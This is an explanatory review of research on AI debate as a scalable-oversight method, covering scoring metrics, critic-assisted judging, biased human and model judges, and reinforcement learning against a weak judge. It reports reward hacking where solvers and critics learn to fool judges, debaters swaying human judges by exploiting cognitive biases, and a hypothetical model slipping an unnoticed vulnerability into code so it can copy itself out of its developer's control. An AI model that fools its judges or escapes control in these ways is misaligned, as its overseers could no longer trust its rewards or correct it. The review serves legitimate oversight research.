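The number *β* represents how loosely the model follows its incentives. When *β* is 1, the model argues for the truth about 80% of the time at a score of 1.4 and about 57% of the time at a score of 0.3. As *β* approaches zero, the model always picks the side with the higher reward, however small the difference. The researchers set *β* to 1 in their results without measuring it in a trained model.

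For a model that follows its incentives perfectly, the important figure is the share of questions with a positive score. In a simultaneous debate between identical models, the score is positive exactly when the judge is right, meaning it gives the true answer more than 50% probability. Judge accuracy, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues set out to replace, therefore equals the share of questions on which the model would do best to be honest. For these debates, accuracy is arguably a better guide to the model's behavior at the end of training than the average of the new score.

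Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues see the problem with averages and propose looking at the worst scores in future work. They give the example of a model that writes code, where a single vulnerability that the judge misses might let the model copy itself out of the developer's control. But the worst score alone may not separate methods very well, because a judge who is certain of a falsehood in even one simultaneous debate gets the minimum of −2. The average over the worst 5% of questions would be more informative, but would need far more than 100 questions.

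The same experiment offered some support for the trend reply, but that support is also weaker than it looks. Since consultants have no Elo rating from contests, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured a model's ability by its expected agent score, the reward it would earn on average given how often it chose each side. In debate, models with a higher expected score also had a higher agent score difference. But when a model debates a copy of itself simultaneously, both numbers are calculated from the same judge's belief. A more decisive judge raises the expected score and, if usually right, tends to raise the agent score difference too, so some of the relationship follows from the definitions. The slope was also much steeper for one-sided argument (12.1) than for debate (0.7 to 2.0), so relying on these slopes would mean preferring one-sided argument to debate.

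A method that rewarded the truth on every question could still fail to prevent other kinds of bad behaviour. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and argue honestly while revealing information in the transcript that it should have kept private. A score based on true and false answers can't detect this. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say their framework could extend to behaviour graded on a scale instead of as right or wrong, but someone would first have to decide what value to give each kind of behaviour.

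### Models told to argue for the wrong answer

The agent score difference is meant to measure what training would reward, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues trained no debaters. They told models which answer to defend, and they accept that their results depend on current models being able to imitate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". They prompted the models to argue as strongly as possible, and even to look for a reading of the question that would make the assigned answer right. Training might produce better lies, which would raise *f* and lower the score.

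A debater that argues for a false answer also isn't always lying. Carro and colleagues point out that lying requires believing the claim is false, and a debater may sincerely believe the wrong answer it has to defend. This rarely matters on easy mathematics, because a strong model usually knows which solution is correct. But on questions near the limit of its knowledge, a model may be most convincing when it sincerely believes a wrong answer.

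In their experiment, each of the four models argued both for and against its own position before a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge, and all four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result also suggests that some of the reward for truth in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' experiment could be a reward for sincerity. If so, the score would overstate how well debate corrects a model's honest mistakes.

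The judge may have contributed to this result, however. It chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs were responsible. If similar training had given the debaters and the judge similar opinions, a debater arguing for its own belief would often have been defending a view the judge already held. The weaker results when debaters argued against their beliefs don't seem to be due to poor writing. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, it rated the ones that went against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

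Carro and colleagues also found that their judge strongly favoured whoever spoke second in a sequential debate. The agent score difference can cancel out this kind of bias. Suppose a model always speaks first and loses 0.10 of the judge's belief because of it. Beliefs of 0.85 and 0.15 become 0.75 and 0.05, but the gap is still 0.70. This may be one reason speaking order made no significant difference in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' results.

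Changing the formula cannot correct for lies that the models never attempted. Finding those lies requires training the models against the judge, which Kenton and colleagues tried in 2026.

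## Critics that help a weak judge label answers right or wrong

Most debate experiments require one model to defend a false answer. Elasky and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2026. A model answers a question, a copy of that model acts as critic by saying whether it agrees, and a weaker judge labels the answer right or wrong. For three of five pairings of models, the critic clearly improved the judge's labels compared with open consultancy, even though the judge could see the whole problem. For the other two, the critic made no detectable difference.

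### A critic that is free to agree

The proposer writes a solution, and the critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Each then makes two speeches. In open consultancy, which Google DeepMind's 2024 study also tried, the proposer defends its solution alone. There are two shorter formats. In one, the judge sees only the solution, which is close to how developers normally use a model to score answers. In the other, the judge also sees the critic's opening statement.

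The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each logic puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and produce a new grid exactly. A computer can check both kinds of answer. Neither task has a hidden passage that the critic could quote to help the judge.

Since the critic may agree, many of these exchanges are not strictly debates. A researcher who had worked on the earlier two-sided experiments commented on the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), calling the method "a scaffolded grader" and saying that the adversarial version is the one that needs testing. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their method was not adversarial. They plan to train models on a version that rewards debaters only when they disagree and penalises both when they agree on a wrong answer. So far,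 they have measured how much a critic helps when nothing rewards it for misleading the judge.

### Why they replaced accuracy

Suppose a proposer gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the judge approves them all. The judge's accuracy is 80%, but, as with OpenTrust, the proposer gets the same reward for wrong answers as for right ones.

Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two. For right answers, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were correct, and recall is the share of right answers that it approved. The F1 score combines them:

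F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 80% accurate. For the right answers, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. It finds none of the wrong answers, so its F1 for those is zero. The average of the two scores, called macro-F1, is 0.44. A second judge who rejects ten of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones is also 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.69.

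The researcher who objected to the format also objected to this measure, because macro-F1 can give a judge a higher score merely for approving less often. If half the answers are right, a judge who approves 50% of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so the measure could have favoured debate in the comparison.

Elasky and colleagues answered this with calculations. In one of their pairings, the judge approved 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would produce a difference of only about one point of macro-F1 (a point being 0.01), and the actual difference was 14. They also reported plain accuracy:

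| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 0.6 (not significant) |

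The new measure makes the gains look larger, but the same three pairings benefit under either measure, and the other two gain nothing in macro-F1 or accuracy. This change of measure is better founded than most in the dispute over debate, because it follows from the purpose of a reward and skeptics can check it against the old measure.

The change also matters little for the older null results. When Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct judging in 2024, the judge chose between one right answer and one wrong one, so it couldn't score well by approving everything. The change matters more for their open consultancy results, where a judge could score well just by accepting the model's answer.

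### Fewer wrong answers approved

Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongly approving an answer does more harm in training than wrongly rejecting one, because a false approval teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. This argument slightly understates the harm of false rejections, since many training methods make a model less likely to repeat any answer that scores below its average.

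The table gives the share of all answers that each judge wrongly approved, with the share it wrongly rejected in brackets.

| Judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0% (21.0%) | 27.7% (2.5%) | 18.5% (0.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% (10.8%) | 18.3% (0.8%) | 8.3% (0.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0% (4.7%) | 16.0% (3.5%) | 8.7% (3.4%) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0% (3.7%) | 13.5% (4.6%) | 13.5% (3.4%) |
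| Qwen3-4B | 11.3% (13.8%) | 13.3% (10.3%) | 14.9% (7.5%) |

Compared with consultancy, debate cut the share of all answers that were wrong but approved by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings, without adding false rejections. With Qwen3.5-35B, about 26% of the answers were wrong, which means the judge approved about 61% of the wrong answers after consultancy and 33% after debate. It approved about 95% of the right answers in both cases, so their advantage in approval rate rose from roughly 34 percentage points to 62.

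That gap between the two approval rates is a standard statistic called Youden's J, which Elasky and colleagues added after the objection to macro-F1. It is close to the agent score difference that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed, except that it compares right and wrong answers to different questions. It also describes the incentive more directly than macro-F1, which gives extra weight to whichever kind of answer is rarer, not to false approvals in particular. If 80 of 100 answers were wrong, a judge who rejected everything would also get a macro-F1 of 0.44.

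The choice of baseline matters here too. Claude Opus 4.5 approved slightly more wrong answers after debate than when it saw only the solution. Its labels still improved overall because, without the debate, it had rejected many right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that for a critic to help, it has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what it says. The debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, but two of the pairings gained nothing, so that advantage alone is not enough.

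In one successful case, the task was to write a program that builds a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program only rejected totals below *n*. The judge alone retraced the sample cases and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of three, saw that the total had to be at least five, and rejected the program.

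In one failed case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output when *n* was zero. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had a Claude Opus model review the judges' written reasoning to see how common each pattern was. When judges in the successful pairings reached a correct verdict in a full debate, they had done some checking of their own at least 91% of the time. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked the Claude model's ratings.

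However, written checks may not show what decided the verdict. In a later version of the forum post, Elasky and colleagues reported that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is due to question difficulty, since critics get harder questions wrong more often. But they concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. If so, the second half of their condition is in doubt, and a developer could get similar labels from the critic alone. That would be safe only if the critic, a copy of the model under supervision, were honest.

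The gain also depended on the judge's instructions and strength. The original instructions told the Qwen judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests. With simpler instructions, the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 7.3, because the judge did better under consultancy. Replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters cut the original gain to 3.3 points, and making both changes cut it to a statistically insignificant 1.9. Debate's score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout. This fits the idea that a critic is useful to the extent that it knows more than the judge, but it also means a developer should try improving the judge first.

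### How much five pairings can show

Elasky and colleagues call their condition a hypothesis. They arrived at it by looking for what separated the three successful pairings from the other two, and many explanations would fit so few cases. The successful pairings were also the most capable. They met both parts of the condition and the other two met neither, so the experiment can't show which part matters. The two null results don't prove there was no effect, because the tests could have missed gains of three to five points.

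The researchers later tested three of the pairings on mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, including the gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing from debate on code. So whether debate helps depends on the task as well as the models. But consultancy was a poor baseline here. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 with the solution alone. The smaller Qwen judge scored 0.575 with debate and 0.625 with the solution alone. A developer who already scores answers without speeches would have gained from debate in only one of the three pairings.

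Bad answer keys can also distort the results. In an earlier experiment on a programming test called BigCodeBench, the same researchers found that judges approved 90% of answers marked wrong after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers blamed the test and found problems in 57% of its tasks. One task asked for a series that included both its first and last day, but its checking program required one day fewer, so a correct solution was marked wrong. Their explanation is credible because their review independently found nine of the ten publicly reported faults they sampled. Still, they dropped this test and several others before settling on the ones where debate did well.

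### One criticism was enough

Rebuttals did not help the judges. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. On code with the larger Qwen models, using only the opening cost about a third as much as a full debate. Rebuttals also brought little benefit in Google DeepMind's 2024 study and in the work with trained debaters on QuALITY, so the finding is now fairly consistent.

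Extra rounds of debate may help during training. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that an extra round helped when they trained a model against a deliberately weakened judge, and they called this tentative evidence for longer debates.

Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a second consultant that had its own answer. This didn't significantly help the larger Qwen judge, and it made the smaller one worse. The critic therefore seems to have helped by examining the proposer's answer, not just by adding another speech.

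### Selecting answers as a stand-in for training

None of this shows what happens when a proposer learns to win. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) describes a cheaper approximation of training. For each question, the researchers collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 in model calls. They then calculated which solution would win if the proposer chose the best of several solutions and the critic chose the best of several critiques.

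If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom in a pool of *N*, this is the chance that it comes out best among *n* random draws:

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The solution the judge rates highest out of 50 is selected 18% of the time with ten draws, compared with 2% with one draw. Raising the number of draws, *n*, therefore simulates a proposer trained more heavily to get the judge's approval.

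Arcadia Alignment measured how often the selected solution was right, whereas the earlier best-of-N studies measured the judge's accuracy. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge was a smaller Qwen model that answered in one word, and the critic always had to attack the solution. The main results cover 28 questions in programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs.

On programming, selecting solutions to convince a judge that had no critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a failure called judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think did not explain the gains on programming and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on proofs.

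Selecting the strongest critiques made no significant difference. Suppose, for example, that the judge scores a flawed solution 0.9 and a sound one 0.7 before seeing any critiques. Two critiques lower the flawed solution's score to 0.8 and 0.2, and two others lower the sound one's to 0.65 and 0.55. Averaging these scores already puts the sound solution ahead, 0.6 to 0.5, so using only the harshest critique of each doesn't change the ranking. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging over many ordinary critiques accounted for most of the benefit.

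That is a problem for the theory of debate, which relies on an opponent trying to win. A stronger proposer might require a stronger critic, and the researchers suspect that their questions were too easy to show this. The method also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that real training might find and that works on every question.

One of their own examples suggests that a critic trained against the judge could also learn to produce false counterexamples to correct solutions. A proposer gave a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives six. One critic also calculated six, found no fault in that case, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A second critic calculated four and called this a counterexample, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct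 value is five, because the first step reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. The second critic was right that the formula failed, but its own calculation was also wrong. The judge apparently rewarded it for something that looked like a counterexample.

### Models that try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between models with a collaborative discussion. The study used 620 expert-level questions on which two different models disagreed and exactly one was right. The models look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and after each turn either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the discussion. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending its original answer.

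| Method | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The result counts against using debate to help a judge. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, and judges did better reading arguments from two consultants who never replied to each other. Debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution when the judge was stronger.

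But the result has little bearing on incentives because neither model had any reason to deceive. Jiang and colleagues did not train the models. They told the models in the collaborative version to seek the truth together, and assumed that the models would generally follow instructions. They acknowledge that a dishonest model would threaten both methods.

The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and in the reported counts the collaborative judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The judge therefore made almost no decisions of its own and had no independent protection when the models agreed on a wrong answer. The stronger model in each pair was right on 64.6% of the questions before any discussion, so a judge who always accepted its initial answer would have been more accurate than every method in the table.

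## Judges who begin with false beliefs or biases

The judges in the QuALITY experiments had no reason to hold an opinion about a science fiction story before the debate began. On questions that matter to them, people often already have opinions, which may be wrong. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested debate on judges like these. In two of them, people became more accurate after a debate. Results for model judges were mixed. In the third study, changing an argument's style was enough to shift human verdicts.

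### People with opposing views about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Each person judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing arguments. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing scientific sources. In another 448, a single copy defended an assigned answer.

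| Accuracy before and after | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and skeptics by about seven percentage points. A lone consultant made the mainstream judges less accurate and the skeptics more accurate, so debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and by a statistically insignificant 4.7 for skeptics. They conclude from these margins that debate helped mainstream judges most, but the margins differ because the two groups reacted differently to the consultant.

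In the published counts, judges sided with a truthful consultant in 84% of sessions and with a lying one in 63%, a gap of 21 points. In debate, the honest side won 70% of the time and the dishonest side 30%, a gap of 40 points. A model would therefore have had about twice as much to gain from honesty in debate as in consultancy.

The study was only a mild test of false beliefs, though. Before the debates, the skeptics were right about nearly as many claims as the mainstream judges, so their general outlook had caused few extra mistakes.

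### Correcting people's mistakes about science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) created a larger difference between their groups. Their paper, accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covers 507 judgments by humans and more than 75,000 by models. They wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For each topic, they first asked about a general belief, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research. Someone who thinks no such aircraft exists will probably choose the answer about research.

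The general beliefs predicted mistakes. Among people who went on to read a debate about the same question, those with the right general belief answered 62% of the narrower questions correctly before reading it, and the others answered 20% correctly.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each other, each writing three turns of up to 100 words. A debater with a false answer also had to defend the false general belief behind it. The researchers asked the judges not to look anything up, so they had no source to check claims against. Each person judged only one debate.

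Judge accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028). After assigned consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no significant change. Counting who changed their minds makes the contrast clearer:

| | Began wrong and switched | Began right and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, 92 people | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Assigned consultancy, 80 people | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

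People changed their answers more often after consultancy, but they switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right almost equally often. After debate, those who had been wrong were more than three times as likely to switch as those who had been right. Random switching would not produce this difference, so the debates must have given people some reason to prefer the correct answer. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy fell slightly.

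The final accuracy of 57.6% is still low, and with only 92 judges it is not reliably better than a coin toss. People whose general belief was wrong improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them still gave the wrong answer. People whose general belief was right improved from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant by itself after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one question helped people answer another. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because the result is so close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. However, the difference between the two experiments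 could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

### Eight model judges

The researchers gave the same debates to eight models. These are the results when the models judged without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
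| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, got significantly worse. Gemma got worse mainly because of the order of the arguments. Each debate appeared in both orders, and Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when the false side did. It chose whichever argument came first in about 70% of debates, and Llama did the same. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias in the score, but it doesn't help the judge understand the arguments better.

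The paper's title contrasts people who correct themselves with models that don't. Part of that contrast comes from where the judges started, because a judge who is usually right has few mistakes to correct and many correct answers to lose. Let *p* be the share of questions the judge gets right beforehand, *c* the share of its mistakes that debate corrects, and *l* the share of its correct answers that debate overturns. Accuracy then changes by:

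(1 − *p*)*c* − *pl*

Debate therefore helps only if the starting accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *l*). The published figures give these values:

| Judge | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers lost | Debate helps below |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 | 97% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave up correct answers at the same rate as people, 10.5%. It was worse than people at correcting mistakes, but its accuracy started at 85.3%. If people had started at that accuracy and switched answers at the rates they did, debate would have lowered their accuracy to about 81.5%. This calculation is rough, because the counts are small and someone who knows an answer is harder to talk out of it than someone who guessed. Still, it gives little reason to think that people are better judges than models in general. GPT-5.2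 was better than people at both keeping correct answers and correcting mistakes.

The high starting scores also limit what the experiment can show about supervision. The facts behind the questions were probably in the models' training data, whereas debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge doesn't know. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that the more capable judges were not much weaker than the debaters. Experts in the relevant fields did not check the statements.

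### When a flat average hides opposite changes

To get model judges that started with a false belief, the researchers put a general belief in each judge's instructions. Half the judges received the true belief and half received the false one.

| Judge | Given the true belief | Given the false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
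| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

With debate, GPT-5.2 gained 26 correct verdicts among judges with the true belief and lost 22 among those with the false one, so its average rose by only one point. Claude Sonnet 4's results moved in the same directions, but the changes were too small to be significant. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both groups, as people had, so not all model judges show this split.

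For training, GPT-5.2's split is worse than if debate had no effect. An honest debater facing the misinformed version of the judge wins 5.6% of the time, while a liar wins 94.4%. A debater that can work out what the judge already believes will earn more by agreeing with the judge than by telling the truth, and the debate has increased the reward for agreeing.

However, the instructions may have created much of this effect. They asked the judge to answer from an assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could reasonably treat this as a request to play a character. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of the 30 mistakes it made on its own, but only 6 of the 165 it made after receiving a false belief. The effect of debate on a judge's own mistakes therefore matters more to developers, although there were too few of these mistakes here to estimate it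 precisely.

### Swaying human judges with style

None of these debaters were told to exploit their judges' biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when a debater does exploit them. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and the judges had not read the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in styles designed to exploit common human biases. They did this equally often for the honest and the dishonest side, to separate the effect of style from that of truth. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates.

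Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulative style, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The average shift towards the manipulative speaker was half the difference, or 8.6 percentage points (p = .002). None of the four styles tested had a significant effect by itself.

Of the judges who read a manipulated debate and explained their verdict, 121 of 196 (62%) sided with the manipulative debater. Including judges who gave no explanation, 174 of 297 (59%) did. If the manipulation had no effect, the share should have been about 50%, since each side used the manipulative styles equally often.

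The unaltered debates complicate this result. In them, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker's suspect, and manipulation by the first speaker did not raise that share. Manipulation by the second speaker raised that side's share from 29% to 50%. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the average shift of 8.6 points is more reliable than either of these comparisons.

Liu and colleagues also filtered the debates. They showed each one to six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. This filtering probably made the effect larger, but training would select arguments in much the same way, by keeping those that persuaded the judge.

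A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond. The researchers rewrote one side but left the other side's words unchanged, so nobody pointed out the manipulation. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on an opponent who points out such problems. The experiment shows that human judges are vulnerable, but not how well a trained opponent would protect them. There is some reason to think pointing out the manipulation would help. The 88 judges who later identified the manipulated side had followed it less often than the rest had (48% of the time, compared with 63%), although they were no better at finding the culprit.

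Even without manipulation, judges picked the culprit only about 51% of the time. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed, but this is still a poor result for the honest side. Judges were more accurate when the honest debater spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%), which resembles Gemma's bias. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the difference may instead be because the two stories with the honest debater first were easier.

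### Throwing out the doubtful verdicts

A judge who makes mistakes like these might still be useful in training if the judge had low confidence when making them, as assumed in the calibration reply. Carro and colleagues tested this on human judges by pooling verdicts from their main debate experiment and one in which people discussed the debate afterwards. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts, 74.0% among those given with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among those given with at least 85, which made up only 27.6% of the total.

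Verdicts given with confidence below 85 were right about 56% of the time, so a developer would lose little by discarding them. People's confidence after a debate is therefore informative, and part of the calibration reply holds even for judges who often start out wrong. But the confident judges were not well calibrated, since those who reported at least 85 were right 75% of the time. A developer who kept only their verdicts would still reward a falsehood in one of every four. Raising the minimum confidence from 75 to 85 barely improved accuracy, so a stricter rule might not remove the remaining errors.

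Khan and colleagues' human judges did much better on QuALITY, where 94% of their confident verdicts were right. Those judges could rely on verified quotations, while the people in the science debates could rely only on what the debaters said.

In the COVID-19 study, the judges' confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 with debate, compared with 0.335 with consultancy. But an equally accurate judge who always reported 70% confidence would have scored 0.21. The worst result came from the detective stories, where judges who chose one of the two highest of seven confidence ratings were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to have followed the manipulative debater.

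Confidence was even less useful in models that held false beliefs. When Carro and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 and other models on panels, the models were more confident in answers that agreed with the belief in their instructions, whether or not those answers were true. Judges with a false belief were more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one in only 10% to 37% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Keeping only their most confident verdicts would have made the training signal worse. Gemma reported average confidence above 93 in every condition, however inaccurate it was.

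### Adding more judges

Voting worked better for people than for models. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it, or to 65.3% when confident votes were given more weight. Discussing the debate afterwards made people more confident but no more accurate.

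Panels of models did not improve significantly after debate under any voting method, and seven judges were not significantly better than three. A majority is more reliable than one judge when the members make different mistakes, but copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the same false belief tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring these copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped seven-judge panels drawn from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those models also had different personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using different personas.

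### Weak models as substitutes for people

One reply to the poor results with models is that a weak model is a bad substitute for a human judge. A person who knows little about a topic can still follow an argument and notice an evasion, while a small model may pick whichever side is presented first. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models may also be less used to judging debates than to answering questions.

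The COVID-19 study supports part of this reply. After debate, GPT-4o was almost exactly as accurate as the human participants on the same claims (69.8% compared with 70.1%), but it did not predict their individual verdicts well. It gave the same verdict as the person only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree about 58% of the time, so much of the agreement came from both being right.

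Giving the model a person's demographic profile and views on COVID-19 raised its accuracy to 78.5% when the debaters knew the profile, but did not bring its verdicts closer to that person's. In the science debates, models with assigned beliefs were on average about as accurate as humans, so the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to be general.

But the reply also weakens some of the evidence for debate. Khan and colleagues' finding that stronger debaters lead to more accurate verdicts came entirely from model judges. If models are poor substitutes for people, we can't infer from that trend that people would judge better as debaters improve.

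The reply matters even less if the judge in training will be a model. Sessions in the COVID-19 study took people about 11 minutes each, so 10,000 debates would take more than 1,800 hours of human work, and the debaters' strategies would keep changing during that time. Kenton and colleagues used a model judge for their training experiments in 2026. For a developer who does the same, the failures of Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4 are direct evidence about the kind of judge that would set the rewards, and good results with human judges don't make up for those failures.

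People could still check and correct such a judge. Arnesen and colleagues made their model judge more accurate by retraining it on human verdicts, and a developer could have people judge a small share of the debates throughout training to find the model's errors. GPT-5.2's results without assigned beliefs suggest that some models can judge well enough. Before using a model as a judge, a developer would need to measure how often debate corrects its mistakes and how often debate overturns its correct answers, on questions as difficult as those in the planned training.

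## Reinforcement learning against a weak judge

A model that judges debates well may do much worse after other models have trained for a long time to win its approval. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training a model to solve mathematics problems for the approval of a weaker judge, with and without a critic attacking its solutions. Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge and its answers got worse, whereas with the critic its accuracy rose and stayed up. But in early runs with no limit on how much the critic could write, the critic learned to fool the judge instead.

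### Solver, critic and judge

The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They all had known answers, but the researchers used these only to measure results and to train one comparison model. In the other runs, the judge provided the rewards, as it would on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

The model being trained was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was never updated during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

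In the baseline, ordinary RLAIF, the model acts only as a solver. It writes a solution, and its reward, *r*, is the share of the judge's eight votes that accept the final answer. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short response before the judge votes. The solver still receives *r*, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. Training updates the model from its results in both roles. In either role, the model can reason privately before writing, and the judge sees only the final text.

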